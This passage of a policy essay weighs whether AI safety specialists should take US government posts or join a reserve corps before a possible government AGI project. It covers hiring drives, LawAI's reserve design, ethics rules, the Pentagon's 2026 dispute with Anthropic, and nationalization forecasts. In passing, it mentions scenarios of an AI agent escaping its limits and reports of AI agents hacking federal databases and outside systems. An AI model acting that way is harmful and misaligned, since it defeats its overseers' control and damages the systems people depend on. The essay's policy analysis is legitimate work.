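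China's actions so far give some support for restraint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI, and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would require. But governments can hide their plans, and China's latest five-year plan includes a cautious line about exploring ways to develop general AI.

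Rendall and colleagues are less sure than the racing governments that Katzke and Futerman describe that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect submarines and missiles even from a superintelligent attacker. If he is right, the United States has less to gain from an AGI project, and China has less to fear from one. But Rendall and colleagues add that mistaken fears could still make both sides quick to strike in a crisis. AI systems are also harder to count and compare than missiles, so each government might overrate its chances in a war.

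Forethought's researchers are more hesitant. Their best guess is that a single Western project would be "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate so much power, though they are very uncertain. A merger would reduce competition among Western companies, but its effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooled computing power might give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause, but China might respond by centralizing too, and leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find a pause harder to defend. The researchers also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Someone who thought it much higher might accept more concentrated power in exchange for less competition. Forethought later released *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of unfinished papers on a project shared by several governments, which would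 spread control more widely.

The nuclear comparison can also mislead officials about who should hold that control. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that the comparison is steering AI policy off course, though she finds it useful as a warning against giving one person too much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide alone to release a model that criminals might use to harm millions of people. A government project would take that decision from company heads but might give it to the president. Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with threats from AI. More experts in the agencies could help it use that time, even if those experts opposed a government project.

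Forethought's researchers think the gap between a well-run project and a badly run one matters more than whether a project happens. That favors placing specialists who could improve it, but the benefit has to outweigh any increase in the chance of a project. As an invented example, suppose the chance is 20 percent without the specialists, and that they would reduce the expected harm of a project by 5 percent. They would do more good than harm only if they raised the chance by less than about one percentage point.

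Tens of junior recruits probably wouldn't raise the chance of a project by that much through their skills and career interests alone, but they might not reduce the harm by 5 percent either. Supporters can't easily claim that specialists will have great influence over a project's safeguards and almost none over whether it starts, since both kinds of influence would depend on the same access to senior officials.

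### Evidence of hastening

Aschenbrenner's essays warned about China and used the Manhattan Project as a model, but both ideas had been in circulation long before. Critics often suggest that the essays led the commission to recommend a project, and the timing fits, since its report came five months later and shared both ideas. But Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later decided it was a sales pitch. In 2021, a national commission on AI led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt called for much higher military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

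Helberg gave reasons that did not depend on Aschenbrenner's essays. He told Reuters that the first countries to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. He was also an adviser to the head of Palantir, a defense software company that had pressed for more military spending on AI. Aschenbrenner may have influenced the commissioners' wording or made them bolder, but the timing alone can't establish that. Drafts from before the essays appeared, or testimony from the commission's staff about what they read, would be much better evidence.

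American limits on chip exports to China are a closer precedent for what a small group of specialists can do in government. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls in October 2022. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces the key work to several people who had overlapped at a Georgetown University research center and the White House science office, including Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, helped fund the Georgetown center. It also funded the Horizon fellowship and, under a new name, is now Transformer's main funder.

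Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the thinking behind these controls shifted in 2021 and 2022 from a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI to a focus on China, and that policy came to favor helping American companies pursue AGI while slowing China down. If he and Transformer are right, a few people worried about catastrophe helped build a policy of rivalry. But export controls are far from a government AGI project, and some of these people held senior posts that most recruits would never reach. Defense companies and China hawks had also wanted a tougher policy for their own reasons, so nobody can say how much of it these few people caused.

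By one account, American statements about the race have already affected debate in China. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of Trump's AI plan, about a race for "global dominance", had made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. Hiring tens of specialists wouldn't get the same attention in Beijing as a president's plan.

Evidence that placement itself hastens a project would have to come from inside the agencies. A memo that recommended starting because the agency now had safety staff would be strong evidence, and so would a specialist's own proposal for a crash program. If officials told Congress that the presence of these experts made a project safe, that would show that the experts' credibility had played a part in advancing it. If the agencies that hired the most specialists were also the first to propose AGI programs, that would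 be weaker evidence, because an agency already planning a program would want to hire specialists. Memos showing that officials delayed or dropped a project after specialists advised against it would be evidence against the objection. Most of these documents would be classified, so people deciding whether to take these posts now are unlikely to see them.

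## The case for staying outside and joining a reserve

Specialists could also keep their current jobs, go through vetting in advance, and enter government only when officials call on them. People who favor such a reserve agree that the government will need experts who can start classified work at short notice, but they think those experts should spend the years before then where researchers build and test the most advanced models.

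Knowledge of AI models goes out of date quickly. LawAI, a law and AI research institute, interviewed people in government, industry, universities and nonprofits for *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) and found that most American experts in AI security work outside government. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security, while government teams are small and overstretched. A specialist who left one of these companies for an agency today might know the agency well by the time a project began, but her knowledge could be several generations of models behind that of her former colleagues.

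The government would also struggle to keep many of these people on its permanent staff. The ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, while the median software engineer at an AI company earned more than $500,000, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal civil service, can approve higher pay for critical posts, but only up to $253,100, according to its *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026).

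A reserve would also take fewer critics out of public debate. Its members could keep publishing research and testifying before Congress, although they would not be allowed to disclose what they learned on duty.

### Earlier recruitment drives

The idea of an AI reserve dates back to at least 2021, when Eric Schmidt's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed a digital reserve corps of civilians with established careers elsewhere, who would work for the government at least 38 days a year. The commission also proposed a digital service academy, a university to train new civil servants, who would owe the government several years of work after graduating.

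The Biden administration's AI talent surge used ordinary hiring on a larger scale, bringing in about 250 people between October 2023 and October 2024, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. It is unclear how many stayed. Some were probably among the more than 300,000 employees the federal government lost in 2025, a figure reported in Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). A specialist who takes a government post years before a project starts runs the same risk of losing it when the administration changes, while a reservist would still have her regular job.

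The Trump administration announced its own hiring drive, the US Tech Force, on December 15, 2025. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told agencies in a memo that the government had "critical skills gaps" in AI, cybersecurity and data science (Bogardus (2025), in *Trump team plans ‘US Tech Force’*). He planned to recruit about 1,000 technologists a year for terms of one or two years. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, Mahmood reports. About thirty companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, agreed to offer training, nominate employees or consider former fellows for jobs.

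Interest from applicants doesn't guarantee that agencies will hire them. OPM finds and assesses the candidates, but each agency must hire and pay its fellows from its own budget. LawAI compares this with the Presidential Management Fellows, an older program in which OPM chose finalists and agencies decided whether to hire them. In the program's last ten years, on average, half the finalists never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and slow hiring may have led some candidates to look elsewhere. The government ended the program in 2025.

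The Tech Force's fellows work for the government full time, so it is not a reserve, and those who come from partner companies must resign or take unpaid leave. It also has little to do with AI safety. Its listed projects include deploying AI in agencies, building applications and modernizing data systems. LawAI suggested adding projects to test and monitor advanced models, partly because this work might attract better applicants.

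In June 2026, OPM and the Pentagon opened a military branch called War Force (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). Applicants had to be American citizens eligible for a Secret or Top Secret clearance, according to OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*. OPM wanted software engineers to install and maintain AI systems, sometimes alongside individual military units. A safety specialist could get a clearance this way, but she would probably spend her term helping troops use finished models.

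### LawAI's reserve corps

The most detailed design for a reserve is LawAI's national AI reserve corps, intended for emergencies that LawAI thinks could plausibly occur within two to five years. In its scenarios, an attacker might use an advanced model to speed up a cyberattack, or trigger a hidden flaw in an AI system that runs critical infrastructure. An AI agent might escape its limits and spread across networks, or a defense system might misinterpret data and set off an accidental military escalation.

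Officials would need outside experts within days or weeks, but even the government's faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months, and a high-level clearance can take longer. Those routes have other limits:

- Agencies can borrow staff from universities and nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but not from companies that operate for profit.
- They can appoint consultants from companies, but the consultants may not do work that regular employees already do.
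- They can make emergency appointments for a "critical hiring need", but only for 60 days in any 12 months.

LawAI would therefore have the government finish most of the paperwork before it needed anyone. British codebreakers prepared in a similar way before the Second World War, when they drew up a list of academics to call on if war came. A member of the AI corps would go through these steps:

1. A permanent program office recruits her for a particular skill, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or tracing how an attacker tampered with training data.
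2. The office sponsors her clearance and checks her finances for conflicts of interest, while she continues in her regular job.
3. She takes part in exercises, perhaps twice a year, in which reservists and officials work through a simulated crisis and then discuss what went wrong.
4. When a real crisis begins, the office sends her to the agency that needs her.
5. She returns to her regular job when the work is done.

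The exercises matter because civilian reserves are especially prone to poor coordination, according to former officials who spoke to LawAI. Members come from different institutions and may not know one another or who has authority over whom. LawAI suggests holding the exercises alongside major AI conferences, which many reservists would attend anyway.

Reservists would serve as special government employees, a legal status for people whom an agency hires and expects to work no more than 130 days in a 365-day period. The status loosens some conflict-of-interest rules. A regular federal employee generally can't accept outside pay for government work, but a special government employee can keep drawing her salary from her outside employer on the days she serves, even if the government is also paying her.

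That exception would help with pay, though LawAI doesn't settle how reservists would be paid. The government could pay them at its usual rates, or Congress could approve a capped stipend or a higher scale. Employers would be encouraged to make up the difference. LawAI also wants job protections like those of military reservists, so that an employer couldn't punish someone for answering a call to serve.

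Congress could create the corps by law, or the administration could set it up through OPM. LawAI prefers legislation, mainly because only Congress can allow much higher pay and provide dedicated funding. It compares four possible hosts for the corps without choosing one.

| Possible host | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Its prestige could attract leading experts, and it has run technical teams before | It has little capacity to run operations, and a new president might lose interest |
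| Department of Energy | It has many scientists and long experience of working with universities and companies | Emergency response isn't its main job |
| Department of Homeland Security | It has legal powers over emergencies and cybersecurity, and already runs a surge force | It has other priorities, and some researchers at AI companies said they would be less willing to join |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body | CAISI's staff understand the technology and know which experts a crisis would require | It has few resources, a heavy workload and little experience of crises |

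The choice of agency would also affect which officials got to know the reservists. A corps at the Energy Department could train alongside the nuclear weapons laboratories, while one at the standards institute would mostly meet civilian officials. If a government AGI project began at the laboratories, the Energy Department's reservists would be more likely to know its managers already.

LawAI also describes a simpler option, in which agencies keep outside experts on retainer through contracts. The experts would get their clearances and building passes early, then bill only for the hours they worked. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already awards contracts for goods and services before disasters happen. But the law restricts contractors from making decisions reserved for the government, such as directing federal employees. A safety specialist on contract could probably advise a project's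 managers to stop training a model, but wouldn't have the authority to stop it.

### Part-time advisers

Other proposals would use outside experts for routine advice and technical work. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, Mahmood proposed a "Tech Force Reserve" in March 2026. Its members would also be special government employees, with the same limit of 130 days a year. Mahmood wants Congress to give the Pentagon $100 million to cover pay and clearances for a trial, and says the Secretary of War could start a smaller trial under existing law.

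This reserve would be structured much like LawAI's but have a different purpose. Mahmood wants the government to adopt AI faster and help the United States win what he calls the AI race. The reservists would therefore be more likely to work on ordinary military systems than on a runaway model. They might spend more time with the officials who decide what the Pentagon buys, because they wouldn't have to wait for an emergency. A safety specialist who wanted to influence those purchases could find this reserve more useful than LawAI's corps, if the Pentagon's managers wanted to hear about risks.

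The Army had already tried something similar in June 2025, when it swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They came from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, and the Army wanted their advice on adopting new technology. The unit is useful evidence that the government will bring in outsiders for decisions that aren't urgent, but weak evidence that it would do the same for safety specialists, because the Army picked senior industry figures and one of their companies, Palantir, was already a major supplier.

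### The reserve in the 2026 memorandum

The federal government has since committed to creating a reserve. In a June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, Trump gave OPM's director until October 3, 2026 to "initiate efforts to establish an AI National Security Strategic Reserve". The director must coordinate with the Secretary of Homeland Security and consult the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence agencies and several White House offices. Members would come from outside government and help with "AI national security issues, as needed".

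This is broader than LawAI's remit, because officials could ask the reserve's members to help design a government AGI project as well as respond to an emergency. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* treats the order as an implicit admission that the government can't permanently hire the experts it would need in a crisis.

Barbee-Garrett (2026), a lawyer who advises government contractors, points out in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* that Trump didn't explain how officials would create the reserve or on what terms they could use a company's staff and private knowledge. She also asks whether companies that want national security contracts will feel obliged to take part. If they do, the reserve might fill faster, but some members would join because their employers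 want good relations with the Pentagon.

The government doesn't appear to have published a list of members, rules for their clearances or a description of their duties. OPM may still have met the deadline, since it only had to begin work by then and could have done so in private. But a specialist who wants to join a reserve can't yet plan around this one. It would be little more than a list of names without early vetting, and she doesn't know whether it will vet members before they are needed.

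Kupor could give the reserve a larger role. He runs OPM and is vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. On October 12 he said the group was considering how the government could check companies' safety claims for itself, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Reservists who have tested advanced models could do some of that work without waiting for a crisis.

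### When officials would call

Officials would decide when to summon a reserve's members, whom to choose and what to ask them. They could pass over anyone known to oppose a project, or ask for help with a narrow technical problem and ignore everything else. A specialist working in an agency can at least send her superiors a warning they didn't request, but a reservist might not know that a project was under discussion, because her clearance wouldn't entitle her to see the plans.

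Defenders can reply that Congress could limit this discretion. LawAI wants the law that creates the corps to set out how agencies call up reservists. Congress could go further and require officials to consult some reservists before approving a large government training run, although an administration in a hurry might resist. Reservists would also be freer to object to an assignment than permanent officials, who might put their careers at risk by objecting, because reservists could return to their regular employers.

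A harder problem for defenders of a reserve is that officials may see no emergency when they choose a project's leaders, goals and rules for stopping. LawAI plans for deployments of days or weeks, after something has gone wrong. If the government took control of AI development gradually, through a series of contracts and security rules, officials might never think to call the corps.

The reserve would do better if a frightening event set off a project suddenly, as Aschenbrenner expects. Reservists might then be in Washington dealing with the emergency while officials planned the project, and they would have clearances and know the agencies somewhat. At five days a week, a reservist could work for 26 weeks before reaching the 130-day limit. That might cover much of the period when the founders were writing the project's rules, but she could serve for less than half of each later year.

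Defenders of a reserve could ask the government to call reservists for planning as well as for emergencies. Trump's wording would allow this, and Detachment 201 is a precedent for using part-time experts as advisers. The government would still need permanent staff who understood the technology well enough to know when to call and what to ask. LawAI limits its proposal to crisis response and says further research is urgently needed on ways to employ more government staff to prevent AI risks. Its corps therefore doesn't remove the case for placing some specialists inside government.

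Employers might also refuse to release reservists. A crisis involving advanced AI would make safety researchers more valuable to their own companies, which might be trying to fix the same problem. Legal job protection would stop a company from dismissing a reservist, but she might still hesitate to leave her team. A company whose own model had caused the crisis might instead want to lend staff to the official response, because doing so might help repair its reputation.

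### Company shares and other conflicts of interest

The people who know most about advanced models often own shares in the companies that make them, because AI companies commonly pay employees partly in shares or in promises of shares to be delivered over several years. LawAI explains that under federal ethics rules, such a promise can create a conflict of interest as soon as an employee receives it, even if she doesn't yet own the shares.

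Special government employees still face the main restriction on conflicts of interest. Federal criminal law bars anyone who works for the government from taking a substantial part in a specific matter that would directly and predictably affect her own finances, her spouse's, or those of her outside employer. A reservist from OpenAI, for example, probably couldn't help decide whether a government AGI project should use OpenAI's models or a competitor's.

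The same rule could hinder the response to an emergency. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that AI agents have already tried to hack into federal databases. If a company's agent did so again, the engineers who built it might understand its behavior best. But the government's response could lead to a costly recall or a lawsuit, so the law might keep those engineers off the team that decides what to do.

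Other restrictions last after the work ends. Former government employees may never represent someone else before the government on a specific matter in which they took a substantial part. MIT's lawyers interpret this strictly and tell staff who worked on a matter for the government that they can't return to it at the university. An academic who helped set up a project's testing program might therefore have to give up later university research connected with that program.

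LawAI thinks careful planning could reduce these problems but not remove them. Ethics officials could examine reservists' finances before a crisis, grant waivers in some cases, and keep company employees away from information or decisions that affect their employers. Agencies could use contractors, whose staff mostly fall outside the rules for federal employees, though officials would still have to prevent the contracting companies from gaining an unfair advantage. A reservist could also sell her shares, but not many people would do that for a few weeks of government work.

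Permanent officials face stricter rules. A safety specialist who left an AI company for an agency might have to sell most of her shares, and Mahmood thinks this discourages many experts from joining. After selling them, she could work on decisions about her former employer with less risk of a financial conflict. Early placement would therefore cost the specialist more, but might make her more useful when the government had to choose between companies.

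A reserve could avoid some conflicts of interest by recruiting more people from universities and nonprofits, who are less likely to own shares in AI companies. But they may have less access to unreleased models, and that access is a large part of the case for leaving specialists outside government. A workable reserve would probably need both company researchers to explain how a model worked and people without a financial stake to advise officials on what to do about it.

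## How likely a government project is and what form it might take

In 2024, people who expected the American government to take more control of AI disagreed about how it would happen. Aschenbrenner forecast a national effort that would merge the leading laboratories within a few years. Others forecast soft nationalization, in which officials would gradually add powers as security concerns seemed to require them. Both camps thought that advanced AI would affect the balance of power and that the government would prioritize its lead over China.

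Those who forecast soft nationalization relied mainly on the industry's size. It had attracted more than $1 trillion in private funding and involved tens of thousands of people. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion, and their AI laboratories were closely tied to their other businesses. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, was worth about $3 trillion. A government that tried to buy or seize such companies would face long court fights and a crash in their share prices. Many officials also believed that competition had put the United States ahead, so a merger might lose that lead. Lighter powers would probably satisfy their security concerns with much less disruption.

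This argument works well against state ownership but less well against a directed consortium, which Aschenbrenner thought the government could form by contract without buying any laboratories. The two forecasts differ mostly over whether the laboratories would merge and how suddenly officials would act. Those who expected gradual control also accepted that full nationalization could happen under the right circumstances.

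They listed thirteen sets of powers, which they called policy levers, each running from light to heavy.

| Lever | Light version | Heavy version |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring and inspections | Permanent government liaisons inside the company |
| Management | Government advisers to the company's leaders | Government-appointed directors and executives |
| Joint work | One-off contracts | Moving key teams into a federal agency |
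| Development | Reports on large training runs | A ban on training above a set size |
| Customers | Identity checks | A government agency as the only distributor |
| Uses | Reports of misuse | Bans on particular uses |
| Computing power | Reports on who holds and uses chips | State ownership of the main computing centers |
| Staff | Clearances for key researchers | Government employment, at the extreme by conscription |
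| Research | Export controls on findings | Government ownership of the results |
| Cybersecurity | Reports of break-ins | Audits by government hackers |
| Containment | Isolated test environments | A shutdown switch in an agency's hands |
| Shares | A minority stake | A complete buyout |
| Profits | Special taxes | A cap on investors' returns |

Many of these levers have precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and in 2008 the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Some of the lightest levers, such as one-off contracts, are routine between governments and industry, and officials could use them for years without directing what anyone builds.

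The levers also affect who would need a clearance. In one hypothetical scenario set in 2029, American intelligence learns that China is developing swarms of autonomous drones. The government responds by putting its own members on the boards of AI companies and requiring the companies' key researchers to have clearances. An alignment specialist who had stayed at her company might then get both a clearance and a place on the team.

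### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The hardest test so far of how the government treats an AI developer was its February 2026 dispute with Anthropic. The company had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first developer of leading models to put them on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to drop its limits on using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Associated Press reported that officials threatened to end Anthropic's contract, label the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that might let the military use Claude without the company's consent.

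After Anthropic refused to give in, Trump told every federal agency on Friday to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defense work. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) called the designation political theater in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* and predicted that it would not survive in court.

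Hegseth relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. One law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On August 27, a federal judge in California ruled that this law didn't cover a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. The judge also found that Hegseth had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

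The other law concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. They had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that officials could now label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions the officials disliked.

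The ruling matters for alignment because developers train models to refuse some tasks partly for safety. Officials can now penalize a developer for training a model this way without having anyone inside the company. In National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, lawyers observe that a legal tool associated with hostile or compromised suppliers may now be used against American companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

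This power has less effect on a company that can do without defense work. Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) described Anthropic as a $380 billion company in February. By September, the appeals court cited reports that it was worth more than $900 billion. A valuation that high also makes a government buyout seem less likely.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree. The full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

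The dispute is good evidence that officials will use severe legal powers against a developer, but much weaker evidence that they want to run one. When Hegseth couldn't get Claude on his terms, he got rid of it. An official who hoped to direct Anthropic's research would have had more reason to keep working with the company.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth chose to exclude the developer rather than carry out his threat to compel it under the Defense Production Act, which would have brought the government closer to directing a developer. Congress passed the Act in 1950 to increase production for the Korean War. It lets the president make a company accept a defense order and fill it before other customers' orders. He can also allocate scarce goods, services and facilities, and demand information about an industry. President Biden used this last power in 2023 to make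 developers report their largest training runs. The Act also gives companies a defense against antitrust suits when they cooperate under an agreement the government has arranged, which could help officials form a consortium.

Officials could use these powers to get an existing model ahead of commercial customers, or to reserve a cloud provider's chips for a government training run. Either would resemble what the government has long asked of manufacturers. The law is less clear when officials want something the company doesn't sell. If they demand Claude without a contract clause that bars certain uses, only the terms of sale change. If they demand a version that no longer refuses requests for those uses, Anthropic may have to retrain the model. The company could then argue that this is a new product, and the usual rules for such orders let a company turn down an order for an item it doesn't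 supply.

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) concludes that what the Act allows depends on what the government demands, and that the Act's ambiguities help both sides. Other experts told the Associated Press that using the Act this way would be unprecedented and might lead to lawsuits. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court has settled the question.

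The objections were also political. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not passed the Act to help Trump and Hegseth "extort American companies". She and Senator Andy Kim warned that using it as a weapon would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the executive branch had overstepped with the Pentagon's threats, which would show other companies what it was willing to do to them.

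Loss of support would matter because Congress has to renew the Defense Production Act periodically. Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* describes a debate over the Act's proper uses before one Senate decision on renewal, after governments had used it in hundreds of ways, some with little connection to defense. A president who stretched the Act to direct an AI laboratory might succeed once, but Congress might then narrow the law.

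### Talk of nationalization

The dispute led several industry figures to talk openly about a government takeover. According to the technology site Futurism, Altman said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added that he didn't know whether this would happen, but "it doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". By October he was describing a merger of the labs as one of several possible futures.

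Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, was more certain. He told a technology summit that the government would nationalize Silicon Valley's technology if the industry took away white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military. The journalist Kevin Roose worried that the dispute was "an early dress rehearsal" for a takeover.

These remarks are weak forecasts. Neither Altman nor Karp gave a percentage or a date, and both had something to gain. Palantir sells to the military, so Karp benefits when other companies believe refusing defense work is dangerous. The journalist Casey Newton suggested that Altman hoped an agreement between OpenAI and the Pentagon would relieve pressure on the whole industry. Still, Altman has said a government project might be preferable, so he has no obvious reason to understate its chances.

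### From the May agreements to the Super Intelligence Force

After February, the administration mostly bought AI, encouraged AI developers and coordinated its own offices. In May, the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. Officials could then replace a supplier that refused their terms, so they had less reason to take over a laboratory. The agreements could still help a later government project, because some company staff would get clearances and learn to work in secure facilities.

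On September 29, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where they signed an accord on how they would develop the technology. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) described it as a voluntary agreement under which the companies would in effect police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). With the president's approval, the companies kept control of safety decisions. But if the accord failed visibly, Congress or a later president could cite it as proof that self-policing doesn't work.

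Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. He had spoken in September of modeling an AI force on the Space Force, the military branch he set up in his first term. The Super Intelligence Force is a much smaller coordinating group and will not work as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, Carter reports, and the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

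The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the federal government's role. Counted from October 4, the deadline is February 1, 2027, though *The Task Force Is Real*, a White Rabbit Report newsletter based on a charter that Politico obtained, says the Force can extend it. Clayton's group will also examine how the government learns about break-ins and other AI incidents, and suggest improvements that need no new legal powers.

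Clayton's appointment brings AI policy closer to the intelligence agencies. He oversees the country's spy services, has no background in the technology industry and has said that "the risk of not being first is high". He told The Wall Street Journal that being first would help the government deal with the risks, particularly those from adversaries. This is close to the reasoning that Aschenbrenner expects to lead to a government project. But someone can also want America to be first and believe that its companies will get there if left alone, and the administration has so far acted on that belief. A specialist who wanted to be near the officials who might propose a project could still reasonably look for a post in Clayton's office.

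The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5, to work with Clayton's group against criminals and foreign states that misuse AI. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying then that development "will continue to be powered by American innovators". According to The White Rabbit Report, the memo behind the task force includes instructions to advise on legislation that would avoid "burdensome regulation". The task force also takes over the work of a group the department had formed to challenge state AI laws. These officials are trying to remove controls on developers, including some much milder than a government project.

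### Pressure for more control

Some of the strongest calls for public ownership come from people who distrust the security agencies. On October 30, Ackerman (2026) wrote in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that the public can't leave AI in the hands of a few very rich men. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, partly because France had paid its industries large sums when it nationalized them in the 1980s. On November 2, he clarified that he wanted the owners to get nothing and suggested using the Defense Production Act.

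His plan would face serious legal obstacles. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from running the country's steel mills during the Korean War because Congress hadn't authorized him to seize them. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A president who wanted to take over an AI company would therefore probably need a new law and a great deal of money.

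Others want public control of only part of the industry. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* uses the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that has generated electricity since the 1930s, as a model. Supporters of this approach want a larger public role in computing centers, electricity supply and data, and in AI models for nuclear fusion, codebreaking and defense. Some propose golden shares, which would let a government veto company decisions that endangered the public and so give officials a say over safety without a secret program. Others would give citizens part of the profits through non-voting shares, which would give officials no say over safety.

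By late November the companies themselves were asking for binding limits. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that the heads of several laboratories spoke out on November 30. Amodei suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and outside evaluators stationed in laboratories. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and said the government might have authority to block training or releases. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people. Each laboratory would have to prove that its safeguards work before crossing the next threshold.

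Several of these ideas match the stronger government powers in the soft nationalization forecast, such as approval of training runs and permanent outside observers in a company. The forecasters expected officials to demand such powers for national security reasons. Instead, some of the largest companies offered them for safety reasons, and the administration was reluctant to accept them. David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large companies can afford to comply with rules that would crush small ones. Trump has argued that a slowdown could help Chinese companies, and that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI. By December 2, eleven weeks after Amodei first called for oversight, Congress had passed no new laws on the subject.

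The November elections may change that. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, since several Republican senators want stricter rules. But Trump opposes binding rules and could veto the bill. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including about 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators if every Democrat voted in favor.

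Measures framed as security have a better chance of being adopted. Wiblin thinks China may be stealing the weights of American models, which would give it fuller access to them than the American government has. He suggests that Congress could bar companies from training more powerful models until they can prevent such theft. Such a law would be a large step toward soft nationalization, because someone in government would have to judge whether a company's security was good enough for the next training run. That official would probably need classified intelligence about Chinese spying to judge this well.

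### The likelihood of each form

The events of 2026 fit gradual control better than a merger. Officials used export controls against one model and a purchasing law against one company, and otherwise relied on contracts and voluntary promises. They did less than the soft nationalization forecast might suggest. Their strongest measures governed who could use a model and on what terms, and they did not publicly take power to approve training or choose a company's researchers.

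A forced merger or a state-run program therefore looks unlikely while Trump is president, unless something changes his mind. Aschenbrenner can fairly reply that he predicted a sudden reversal, and that the period in which he expected a project to start has only just begun. But his argument also depends on a frightening event pushing officials toward running AI development themselves. After AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026, Trump responded with a voluntary accord and a task force. A much worse incident might lead officials to take over development, or it might lead them to impose binding rules on private companies, which the companies' leaders now say they want.

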